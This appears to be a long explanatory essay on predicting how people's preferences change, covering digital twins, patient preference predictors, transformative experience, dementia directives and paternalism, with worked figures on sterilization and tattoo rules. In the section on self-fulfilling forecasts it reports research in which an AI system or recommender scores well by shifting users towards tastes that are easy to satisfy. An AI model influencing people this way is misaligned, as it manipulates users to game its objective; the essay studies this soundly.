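A digital copy of a person, like a relative guessing a patient's wishes, can score well just by giving the most common answers. Correlations across people are a stricter test. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare copies with their originals across many new questions and experiments. The copies' answers correlated only weakly with the originals' answers and varied less from person to person.

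In both projects, people answered within weeks or months of providing the information for their copies. The copies therefore predicted answers to new questions, but not how people's answers to old questions would change. Using a perfect copy of a woman at thirty to answer for her at fifty, without any adjustment, amounts to predicting that her answers will not change.

Such a frozen copy could still score well without predicting any change. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues studied, a copy that exactly reproduced everyone's 2008 answers about values would have correlated at 0.44 with their 2020 answers. Dividing that by people's consistency over one year, 0.53, gives a score of 0.83.

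Researchers could instead instruct the copy to answer as the woman would at fifty. The model would then have to rely on patterns in its training text about how people age, which might reflect how people change on average or might be a stereotype. Researchers could test this quickly with old panels, by building copies from answers that people gave in 2008 and comparing their forecasts with the answers the same people gave in 2020. But a language model trained on recent text has an advantage over anyone making a forecast in 2008, because that text describes the financial crisis, the pandemic and other events in between. A fair test needs either a model trained only on text from before the forecast period or answers that people have yet to give.

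### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors need such forecasts when a patient can no longer make her own medical decisions. In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler proposed surveying many people about treatment and using the answers to estimate what a patient would most likely choose, based on characteristics such as age and sex. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues proposed tailoring the prediction to the individual by training a language model on material such as the patient's own writings and past treatment decisions.

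Researchers can test such a predictor the way they have tested relatives, on people who can still answer questions about imagined illnesses. It should have to do better than both the relatives and always guessing the most common answer. But success would show only that the program can reproduce what people say while they are well. If a healthy woman wrongly believes that life on dialysis would be miserable, a program that accurately predicts her answers will reproduce that mistake.

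Training the predictor on people who already live with the illness would avoid that error. But it would then predict what people in this woman's condition usually want, rather than what she said she would want. Researchers could test which forecast is better by questioning people soon after a diagnosis and again when they are much sicker but can still answer. They could not question the patients who matter most, those who can no longer decide, except for the few who recover that ability and can say what they would have wanted.

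### Combining the two forecasts

Using both the person's forecast and the model's may be better than choosing one, because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. For example, a woman may underestimate how much people's ambitions usually fade by forty, while a model may have no record that she is about to take over her mother's business.

Suppose her forecasts typically miss by 20 points and the model's by 15, that neither is biased, and that their errors are unrelated. A simple average of the two forecasts will typically miss by 12.5 points (half of √(20² + 15²)), which is better than either alone. It is slightly better still to give more weight to the more accurate forecaster. The best weight for the woman's forecast is

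15² ÷ (15² + 20²) = 0.36

which leaves 0.64 for the model and reduces the typical error to 12 points. If she predicts that she will rate success at 80 and the model predicts 55, the combined forecast is 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 55 = 64.

The gain from combining the two forecasts depends on how different their errors are. If the errors correlate at 0.75, a simple average will typically miss by 16.4 points, which is worse than the model alone, and the best combination gives her forecast no weight. This could happen if the model had learned mainly from what people say about themselves, since it would repeat their mistakes.

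In the contest to predict births, adding people's plans to their other survey answers improved predictions, because nothing else in the survey could replace them. But Sivak and colleagues found no improvement when they combined the leading models' predictions. In the register data, the five best models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child, so averaging their predictions could not correct those errors.

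The weights could also vary by forecast. The MovieLens users were less accurate when they felt unsure, so a combined forecast could rely more on the model in those cases. Moeck and colleagues found that people could tell in advance which days would make them feel better or worse than usual, so a statistical method that tracks only past mood ratings might do better if it also used people's forecasts.

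### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A forecast is easier to get right if the forecaster can change the outcome. Imagine a music service that predicts whether a listener will prefer jazz or folk in a year. If nobody interferes, she is equally likely to prefer either, so no forecast can be right more than half the time. Suppose the service predicts jazz and plays her mostly jazz, which raises her chance of preferring it to 90 per cent. Its forecasts will be right for 90 per cent of such listeners, although it has no insight into any of them.

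In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues use a formal model in which a person's preferences can change in response to what an AI system does. A system trained to satisfy her future preferences may score well by shifting her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, while one trained on her current preferences may hold her to tastes she would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues examine several training objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

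The MovieLens experiment shows how to measure influence of this kind. For each of about 1,000 users, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film that could appear among the user's recommendations, one that could appear only in a survey about her expectations, and one that would appear in neither. They needed the survey-only films because asking a user about a film also brings it to her attention.

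Over six months, users watched about 1.2 per cent of the films in the third set, 1.4 per cent of those in the survey set and 3.2 per cent of those in the recommendation set. These estimates cover only the groups in which the website had shown or asked about at least one film. Since the films had nearly the same predicted ratings, the difference comes from the recommendation, not from the website's ability to predict what people would have watched anyway. A test that counted only how often people watched recommended films could not have separated the two.

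Recommendations had a much weaker effect on what people expected to like. On average, they did not reliably move users' expected ratings closer to the website's predictions. Among the users who were least sure of their expectations, expected ratings moved about 0.05 of a star closer. This may understate the effect, because users whom a recommendation had fully persuaded had often already watched the film and so were no longer in the comparison.

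A study of lasting preferences could use the same approach. Researchers would record the model's forecast for everyone, then randomly choose who sees it and who receives advice based on it. The forecasts' accuracy among people who received neither would measure the model's foresight. Any additional accuracy among people who saw the forecasts would measure influence.

Researchers could measure a forecast's influence more precisely by varying the forecast. Suppose the model considers any rating between 55 and 65 about equally likely for a group of people. The researchers tell half of them 55 and the other half 65, and a year later the two halves give average ratings of 58 and 61. A 10-point difference in the forecast has produced a 3-point difference in what people want. Using only forecasts that the model considers plausible would avoid lying to anyone.

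Researchers cannot hide a person's own forecast from her, and she may act on it. A woman who predicts that she will care more about music at forty may join a choir, and her forecast will then come true partly because she made it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen group of participants for forecasts and check whether the others change in the same way. They would also need to decide whether to count the effect against her. A music service that changes a listener's taste has not predicted it, but a woman who correctly foresees how she will change herself arguably shows self-knowledge that no outside forecaster could have.

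## What forecasting errors imply for following present wishes

An adviser with a good forecast of how someone will change still has to decide how much weight to give that person's present wishes. Doctors, financial advisers and AI assistants often act on people's wishes about the future, and many of these wishes rest on mistaken predictions. Whether the mistake is a reason to give a wish less weight depends on why the person has that wish.

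### Wishes that depend on a forecast

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to find her a house in the country because she expects to enjoy living there. Her wish depends on that forecast, since she has no reason to move if she would be no happier there than in her flat. Another woman wants to keep the house her father built, even if she stops caring about it, because she promised him she would. She has not predicted that she will enjoy the house, or even that she will still want to keep her promise. Evidence that people mispredict their feelings is a reason to question the first woman's wish but not the second's.

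The woman who made the promise may still underestimate how much of a burden the house will be. An adviser can reasonably tell her what the repairs will cost and how other owners coped. This information can help her judge how hard the promise will be to keep, but it doesn't affect her reason for keeping it.

Many wishes depend on both predicted feelings and values. A pilot may refuse dialysis both because she expects to be miserable and because she could no longer fly. Her doctor can separate these reasons by asking whether she would still refuse if she turned out to be in a good mood most days. If she would, correcting her forecast of her mood should not change her decision. But her answer is only a guess about a hypothetical case, and she may exaggerate a principle to defend a choice she has already made.

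Some people make a wish because they expect to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears he will lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. Evidence that people underestimate how much they will change does not weaken his request, because he has already allowed for the change. It is less clear that granting such a wish benefits the person who made it. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* treats this as an open problem when the person no longer has the desire by the time what they wanted happens.

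### Why an average error is a poor correction

When a wish depends on a forecast, an adviser might try to correct the forecast by the average error found in research. Suppose people overestimate how much they will enjoy a move by 10 points on average, and their individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast will improve accuracy overall but worsen about 40 per cent of the forecasts, those of people who underestimated their enjoyment or overestimated it by less than 5 points.

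The average error also leaves out how much individual forecasts reveal. Suppose patients predict on average that they will rate their lives at 50 after an operation, and later rate them at 60. One patient predicts 30. Adding the average error of 10 gives 40. But if forecasts and later ratings have the same spread and correlate at 0.28, the average in Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis, the best estimate for her is

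60 + 0.28 × (30 − 50) = 54

An adviser who knew only the average error would predict a rating 14 points too low. Even 54 is only the average later rating for patients who predicted 30. If later ratings have a standard deviation of 15, her own will typically differ from that average by about 14 points.

An average may also come from the wrong group, and often nobody knows which characteristic should define the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss about people who give birth. If half of them call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who plans to decline one, or hasn't decided, cannot take 50 per cent as her own chance. Among payday borrowers, the average error was small, but the less experienced made a much larger one.

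An AI assistant could partly avoid this problem by recording one person's forecasts and their outcomes. If her errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the assistant could typically estimate her average error to within 4 points from 25 past forecasts (20 ÷ √25). This might help her choose holidays or evenings out, but she has no such record to use when deciding whether to have a first child.

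### Experiences that change what a person values

Some experiences change both how a person feels and the standard by which she judges her life. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and changes what she most cares about. Her fictional example is an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

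Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that people cannot make this decision by imagining parenthood, because only parents know what it is like and because people don't know what they will care about once they are parents. Friends can describe only their own experience. A reliable estimate of how much joy and stress to expect would not help enough, because it would leave out the particular character of the experience. In her 2014 book, Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what life as a parent is like and who they will become.

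The strongest objection is that people can know an experience will probably be good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can similarly rely on what others say about the value of motherhood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that an authentic choice requires the person to assign the value herself. That may explain why many people would dislike relying on testimony, but it does not show that the testimony is poor evidence. Strangers' reports were a good guide in the speed-dating experiment, but a speed date doesn't change anyone's values. Parents, however, judge parenthood by values they may have acquired by becoming parents.

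In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values should count. In one of his examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it allows little self-direction. But she knows that people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity, and the job will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. Even if she predicts all of this correctly, she may still not know which job to take.

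Pettigrew proposes that she choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves, using a weighted average of their values. Suppose conservation work would be worth 70 to her throughout, while police work is worth 40 by her present values and 75 by those she would acquire. If her present values get a weight of w, her future values get the rest and her past values get none, police work is worth

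40w + 75(1 − w)

This is more than 70 only if w is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew argues that she must give her future selves some weight because they will live with her decision, though she may favour her present self a little. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her, but these duties do not determine the exact weights.

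*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will want the money back when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit it, partly because people are allowed to give more weight to selves who resemble their present one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit it to the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable for her to favour the morally better values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but then a moral judgement settles the question and the theory adds little, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants advice.

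Paul raises the further difficulty that the method needs a common scale for different selves. Aneri's 75 as a police officer may not mean the same as her 70 now.

### Being glad afterwards

People often try to settle such choices by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this works for some choices and not others. If she stays in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow, and that is a good reason to think she should stay in. If a fourteen-year-old has a baby, she will also be glad she did, but Harman thinks a girl that age should wait until she is older.

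The girl's later preference would be reasonable, because she would love her child. But she does not love that child before conceiving, so she does not yet have this reason for wanting it to exist. If she waits and has a different child, she will probably be glad of that too. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't solve the problem either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet she would be gladder to have had that child than she would have been to have stopped at four.

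Harman concludes that later gladness about a choice is good evidence for it when people are glad because it turned out better, but poor evidence when they are glad because they love someone the choice brought into their lives, or because they can't identify with the person they would otherwise have become. Regret can be equally unhelpful. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

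Harman also applies her argument to parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult he becomes. She assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects this assumption, as many deaf people do. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one possible future, and cites an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs so that he would walk comically. The father could not justify this by predicting that his son would be glad unless he also considered how his son would have felt with sound legs.

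Howard's comparison is a useful check, but the case of the mother of four shows that comparing degrees of gladness can still mislead. Harman's explanation also holds however the dispute about deafness is settled, since the case of the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on that dispute.

Advisers face the same problem when they treat a client's later approval as proof of good advice. In a paper on nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others, Pettigrew discusses people who approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

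### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

A person with dementia may no longer remember the values on which she based her earlier wishes. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems cheerful. Suppose that before her illness she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

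Dworkin would follow the directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls a patient's authority to decide in advance for such circumstances "precedent autonomy". According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, Dworkin also thought that following the directive served Margo's welfare. He gave more weight to her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole good, than to her interest in pleasant experiences.

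The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat a patient who enjoys her life. In her slides *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons to limit dementia directives: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are poor at predicting their quality of life with dementia, and the directives may harm people with dementia.

The objection about prediction is strong if Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, since her cheerfulness shows that she was wrong, but it has no force if she wrote that she did not want to live with dementia even if she were content. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* adds that people who write the most assertive directives often know a lot about the disease. A directive that only lists treatments doesn't reveal the patient's reasons, so a doctor who helps someone write one should ask for them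 and record them.

The strongest objection to Dworkin's view is Dresser's moral one, which applies even when a directive is based on an accurate forecast. Following the directive would end Margo's life even though she now enjoys living and no longer holds the values behind the refusal. Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* also disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If Margo can, her present wishes may express new values as well as enjoyment of pleasant days. The strongest objection to Dresser is that her view prevents a competent person from deciding that contentment alone would not make such a life worth prolonging. Better forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree about how Margo will feel.

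### Asking, informing and waiting

The easiest response is to ask about the forecast, which also shows whether the wish depends on one. An adviser can ask the house buyer what she expects to do on a wet Tuesday in February and how likely she thinks she is to move back, rather than whether she will be happy. Thinking about ordinary days may make her forecast less extreme, as it did for the football fans, but she will still have no experience of the life she is predicting.

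Reports from similar people can supply some of the missing information. An adviser should describe the range of outcomes, including how many people moved back, because people tend to neglect the possibility that things will get worse. The buyer can then judge how similar she is to those people, and the adviser doesn't have to pretend to know how she will feel.

Waiting helps if the wish comes from a passing state, so an AI assistant that receives a drastic instruction late at night could ask again in the morning. But delay can be harmful if a treatment works only when it starts early.

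Keeping options open can help even when nobody knows how a person will change. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching big decisions gradually, for example by living with someone before marrying. The change is then less abrupt, and either partner can still leave. But Paul points out that people can sometimes undo an action without undoing its effect on them. Someone who emigrates and later returns may find she no longer wants her old life.

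### When a reversible option is worth paying for

Suppose the house buyer can sell her flat and buy in the country now, or let the flat and rent in the country for a year first. Renting first costs an extra £6,000. If she buys now and changes her mind, moving back will cost £42,000 in fees, taxes and removals. If she has only rented, it will cost £2,000.

Assume that any change of mind comes within the year, that she can still buy the house at the same price afterwards, that the trial won't put her off a house she would have come to love, and that she wants the lowest average cost. If her chance of changing her mind is p, buying now has an average reversal cost of £42,000 × p, while renting first costs £6,000 + £2,000 × p. Renting first is cheaper if

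p > 6,000 ÷ (42,000 − 2,000) = 15 per cent

An adviser therefore only has to judge whether the chance that she will change her mind is above 15 per cent. If a quarter of similar buyers move back, and she has no reason to think she differs from them, renting first saves £4,000 on average. But if she projects her enthusiasm in May onto the coming winters, she may put her chance of moving back at 5 per cent. She will then value the option at only £2,000 and turn it down.

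The threshold is higher if the trial is less informative. If a year in the country would reveal a change of mind only half the time, renting first is worthwhile only if the chance of one is above 30 per cent. Renting also stops being worthwhile at some point. If she is still happy after a year and has only a 5 per cent chance of changing her mind later, she should buy, because a second year of renting on the same terms would cost £6,000 and save an average of £2,000.

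This calculation assumes that a later change of mind is the better guide. That is reasonable when a wish depends on a forecast, since after a winter in the country the buyer knows more about how she feels there. But Fernando wants to give to charity even though he expects to stop caring about it, so the assumption is not reasonable for him. If he can cancel the gift when he retires, he probably will, so a reversible option would defeat his present wish.

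## Whether predictable errors justify overriding choices

A doctor who expects a young woman to regret sterilization can warn her, ask her to think about it for a year, or refuse to perform it. Overriding a choice means preventing or reversing what a competent person has chosen, for that person's own good. Only refusing does this, and it needs a better justification than advice does because the woman cannot ignore it.

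### The argument for overriding

The argument for overriding people's choices has four factual premises: people make predictable errors about what they will want, someone else can predict it better, the mistake would harm them seriously, and intervening would do less harm than it prevents.

People make predictable errors about some choices. Loewenstein and colleagues cite figures on American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15 per cent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were. Evidence of such errors is strongest for cravings and passing states, and much weaker for changes in values over decades.

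People's errors in predicting their own preferences don't show that anyone else can predict them better. A doctor may know that some of her patients will change their minds without knowing which ones, and experts can be wrong even about the average, as the payday loan specialists were. No published study has yet shown that a computer model can forecast changes in a person's preferences better than that person can.

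How much someone loses by mispredicting her preferences depends on the choice. A person who comes to dislike her tattoo may notice it only in summer, whereas a woman who wants a child and cannot have one may grieve for years. But people tend to overestimate how much bad events will affect everyday life, so an official who imagines the woman's regret may overestimate it too.

The last premise requires a calculation. Even if all four premises are true, the argument also depends on the moral premise that preventing a serious loss justifies stopping a competent adult from risking it.

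### Mill and Feinberg

John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good never justifies compulsion. Gerald Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that this is one of two principles contained in Mill's principle of liberty. The other allows society to use compulsion to protect other people, which hardly anyone disputes.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives several reasons not to override people's personal choices. He thinks ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that decisions about personal matters should rest with the people who will live with the consequences. He also expects that when the public does interfere, it will do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place", because most people judge others' conduct by their own tastes.

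Research on forecasting weakens only Mill's claim about self-knowledge. A woman may know her present feelings better than anyone and still predict her later feelings badly, as the speed daters did when they relied on a man's profile. Mill's other reasons don't require people to predict their own feelings well.

Mill does allow a passer-by to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between voluntary and involuntary choices. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he held harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the choice is voluntary enough, but always a good reason if it is not. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism, and call interference with fully voluntary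 choices hard paternalism.

Feinberg's distinction doesn't settle whether a bad forecast makes a choice involuntary. A woman who believes that sterilization is easy to reverse doesn't understand what she is asking for, and a doctor can stop to correct her. But a woman does understand if she knows it is permanent and only underestimates how much she will want a child at 38. If her mistake made the choice involuntary, so would similar mistakes about marriage, emigration and parenthood, and the distinction would protect very few important decisions. It is more plausible that a choice is involuntary only when someone has false beliefs about the facts or is in a state, such as severe pain, that prevents them from considering the alternatives. A doctor can usually deal with these problems by informing the patient or waiting, without refusing permanently.

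### Rules that help people who err

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) look for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and place little burden on everyone else, an approach they call asymmetric paternalism. One example is requiring lenders to state their charges clearly, since borrowers who already know the charges lose only a moment. A critic on the blog Overcoming Bias accepts that a perfectly benevolent government would pass such laws, but criticises the article for saying too little about how real governments behave.

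Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein favour default options, which apply unless a person chooses otherwise. Their best-known proposal is to enrol new employees in a savings plan and let them opt out. They consider a choice mistaken if people would change it with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower (quoted in Rizzo and Whitman, 2009, *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*).

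Defaults suit savings plans because many employees never get round to joining. They do less to prevent regretted sterilizations or tattoos, because people already have to request these. A clinic could add a default later by cancelling the operation unless the patient confirms it a month after booking. That would prevent some operations that patients no longer wanted, but it would also cancel some for patients who still wanted them and missed the letter asking them to confirm.

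The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people who make mistakes will often ignore a default or a warning too, so the state should sometimes forbid the harmful option. She would support a ban only if it serves the person's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve its purpose. Her main example is cigarettes. Many smokers want to quit, so a ban arguably serves their aims. The argument is harder to make for sterilization, because most people who choose it remain glad they did.

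Pope, a legal scholar who also defends some hard paternalism, sets similarly strict conditions. These include strong evidence, a significant harm and no acceptable alternative that restricts people less.

### What planners would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman argue that planners cannot meet such conditions. To improve people's lives by their own standards, a planner would have to know their true preferences and the size of each of their biases. She would also have to know how people already correct for these biases, how the biases interact, whether a new rule would make people drop their own precautions, and how all of this varies across the population.

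They imagine a worker who tends to drink away his wages on the way home. He may start taking a different route, or ask his employer to pay him through the bank. A planner who taxes alcohol without knowing this makes him pay more for his drinks, even though he has already solved the problem.

Their article is less convincing about evidence. They give little weight to what people say, because anyone can easily claim to want to save more. But researchers can measure errors directly by asking people to predict their own behaviour and then observing it, as Augenblick and Rabin did. A planner also doesn't need complete knowledge to improve on having no rule. She could test a rule on some people and compare them with others, although she would need to follow them for decades to learn about regret over sterilization.

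In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) reply that such studies' findings about particular kinds of people in particular circumstances may not apply to a varied population. The differences between new and experienced payday borrowers support their argument.

In a passage from their 2020 book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman write that policymakers presumably share the biases they want to correct and are likely to rely on simple rules of thumb. Doctors' attitudes to sterilization fit this description, since those interviewed about vasectomy used quite different age cutoffs.

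### Weighing regret against refusal

Suppose a woman has a probability p of regretting sterilization. Refusing her does less expected harm than permitting the operation only if

p × (harm of regret) > (1 − p) × (harm of refusal)

If the probability of regret (p) is 20 per cent, refusing 100 women the operation spares 20 of them regret and denies 80 something they would have remained glad of. Refusal therefore does more good than harm only if regretting the operation is more than four times as bad as being refused one that a woman would never have regretted.

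| Chance of regret | How many times as bad as refusal regret must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

A 20 per cent chance of regret is close to the CREST figure for women sterilized at 30 or younger. The figure for older women was 6 per cent, and at that rate regret would have to be about 16 times as bad.

The benefits of a choice must be subtracted from the harm of regretting it. A woman who at 38 comes to regret her sterilization may already have had ten years without worrying about pregnancy, which a refusal would have denied her. If the regret does her 50 units of harm and those years were worth 20, refusing her would have prevented a net harm of only 30.

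Suppose the woman thinks regret would be ten times as bad as refusal and puts her chance of it at 2 per cent. She will choose the operation, because at 2 per cent regret would have to be 49 times as bad for her to decline. If her doctor convinces her that the chance is 20 per cent, she will decline. Another woman, who thinks regret would be only twice as bad as refusal, will go ahead at either figure. Accurate information therefore changes the decision of the woman who misjudged her risk without preventing the other from having the operation. A doctor who still refuses must claim to know better than the patient how bad regret would be, and evidence about regret rates doesn't support that claim.

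### How better predictions would change the result

Doctors would do less harm if they could tell who was likely to have regrets. Suppose 20 of 100 women would regret the operation, and a test flags 80 per cent of them and clears 80 per cent of the others. It will flag 16 women who would regret the operation and 16 who would not. Since half the women it flags would regret the operation, refusing them is justified if a regretted operation is any worse than refusing a woman who would not have regretted it.

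The table compares three policies, assuming each regret counts as a harm of 2 and each mistaken refusal as a harm of 1.

| Policy | Women with regrets | Women refused by mistake | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everyone | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Refuse those flagged | 4 | 16 | 24 |

Permitting everyone does the least harm unless the test is available, in which case refusing the women it flags does less harm. But the test performs badly when regret is rare. If only 6 women in 100 would have regrets, it flags about 5 of them and 19 others, so regret would have to be about four times as bad as refusal to justify refusing all 24.

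No test this good exists for sterilization. The Belgian vasectomy score wrongly flags so many men that turning away those it flags would be justified only if regret were at least about 3.5 times as bad as refusal.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the doctor responds. If the doctor refuses to operate, a wowho would have been happy with the operation may have to use a contraceptive that makes her ill, or have a pregnancy she did not want. If the doctor offers an extra hour of counselling, she loses only an hour. Suppose that hour counts as a harm of 0.05, and counselling dissuades half of the flagged women who would regret the operation and none of the others. Twelve women then have regrets, and the total harm is 25.6, which is almost as low as under refusal, without anyone being refused the operation.

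### The Medicaid rules on sterilization

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for sterilization only if the patient is at least 21 and signed a consent form between 30 and 180 days earlier. According to *When Safeguards Hinder Access*, the government introduced a 72-hour wait in 1976, after doctors had sterilized poor women without proper consent, and lengthened it to 30 days in 1978. Privately insured women can decide on the day of the procedure, according to The Hospitalist.

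The Hospitalist describes a study of 334 women who had asked for sterilization straight after giving birth. According to MDedge, 161 of them did not receive it, and a problem with the Medicaid form was the main reason for 38 per cent of these, or about 61 women (18 per cent of everyone who asked). Only six of the 161 had the operation during follow-up, which lasted up to three months after the birth.

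Another study, limited to publicly insured women, suggests a larger effect. The Well News' *Obstetricians Call for Shortening ‘Discriminatory’ Postpartum Sterilization Waiting Period* reports that 56 per cent of requests in that study went unfulfilled, with consent requirements a reason in more than two-thirds of those cases. The rules therefore affected at least 37 per cent of all requests. There are other obstacles too, since about a third of privately insured women who ask for the operation don't get it either.

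The Well News cites research in which almost half of the women whose requests for sterilization were unfulfilled became pregnant within a year, compared with 22 per cent of new mothers who had not asked for it.

The form also stops people for reasons unrelated to regret. NEJM Journal Watch describes a common case in which a woman signs it at a community health centre, then gives birth at a hospital that has no access to it. If such accidents happen regardless of how settled a woman's wishes are, and a fifth of women would have regrets, the paperwork stops four women who would have been satisfied for each regret it prevents, the same ratio as refusing everyone.

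No study appears to have compared regret between women who had to wait 30 days for sterilization and similar women who did not. Indirect evidence suggests that the wait prevents little regret. Few women in CREST had regrets after a year, so most regret began long after the wait would have ended. Most women whose operations the pandemic disrupted had not changed their minds after 18 months. The wait may still help women who decide while exhausted after giving birth, though sterilization records offer little evidence of this.

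The rule may be more useful against coercion, which was its original purpose. A woman whose doctor has pressed her to sign has a month to talk to someone else. This protects her from other people, so even Mill could accept it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Pregnancy experts call for Medicaid policy change* reports that experts want policymakers to consult both people harmed by forced sterilization and people who couldn't have the operation because of the wait. If every hospital could retrieve the signed form, fewer women would miss the operation, and patients would still have the month.

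The minimum age has a better statistical basis, because women sterilized young are more likely to regret it. But it forces a 19-year-old to avoid pregnancy by other means for two years, while a privately insured woman of the same age faces no such federal rule.

### Age limits for tattoos

British law has banned tattooing anyone under 18 since 1969. Unlike a doctor's refusal, an age limit always ends, so a seventeen-year-old waits at most a year. Suppose 100 seventeen-year-olds have to wait, 10 lose interest by their birthday, and 5 of those would have regretted the tattoo. The limit is worthwhile if one regret is more than 20 times as bad as a year's wait. That is possible, since a tattoo can last sixty years, though laser removal reduces the harm.

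There seems to be no direct evidence on whether age limits reduce regret about tattoos. Researchers would have to compare people who grew up under different laws, including those who went to unlicensed tattooists.

Unstable preferences alone cannot justify setting the age limit for tattoos at 18. In the German panels, people's values kept changing until about 40, and hardly anyone would ban tattoos until then. Mill instead exempts children from his principle because society is still responsible for educating them. A fixed age is crude, but it is easy to apply and leaves less room for prejudice than asking each tattooist to judge who is mature.

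### Cooling-off periods and self-chosen limits

Rizzo and Whitman distinguish waiting periods before a decision takes effect from periods in which a buyer can cancel. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) lists waiting periods for guns, abortion, sterilization, marriage, divorce and adoption in various jurisdictions.

A right to cancel a purchase burdens careful buyers little, although it may raise prices. It may also protect people less than they expect. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that buyers don't foresee how attached they will become to what they own, so they overestimate how willing they will be to return it. This makes money-back guarantees cheap for shops to offer. A required wait before the purchase avoids this problem but delays every buyer.

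The best evidence that a short wait can prevent serious harm concerns guns. Michael Luca and colleagues found in 2017 that waiting periods for handguns reduced gun deaths in American states. Loewenstein and colleagues note that much suicidal behaviour follows a fairly short period of misery, which may pass during the wait. But gun deaths also include murders, so part of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. For ordinary purchases, catalogue returns show that some customers use a right to cancel, but they don't show whether those customers have fewer regrets.

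People can also impose limits on themselves. Someone who borrows impulsively could ask her bank to hold any new loan for a day. Rizzo and Whitman regard such choices as the best evidence that a person has a problem and wants help. They also think that offering people more tools for self-control is the only way to find out what would help.

Voluntary limits don't override anyone's choice if people understand them when they sign up. But people who are naive about their self-control see no need for such limits, and some people sign up out of confusion, as with the contracts for going to the gym more and less often. Those experiments recorded gym visits but not later regret, so they don't show that commitments reduce it. A bank could reach more of the borrowers who are naive about their self-control by making the one-day hold the default and letting customers switch it off in advance, when they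 are calm.

### Autonomy when the predictor is right

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal objections to paternalism. The practical objection is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run. The autonomy objection is that it violates a right, whatever its consequences. Predicting people's future preferences perfectly would resolve much of the practical objection but not the autonomy objection.

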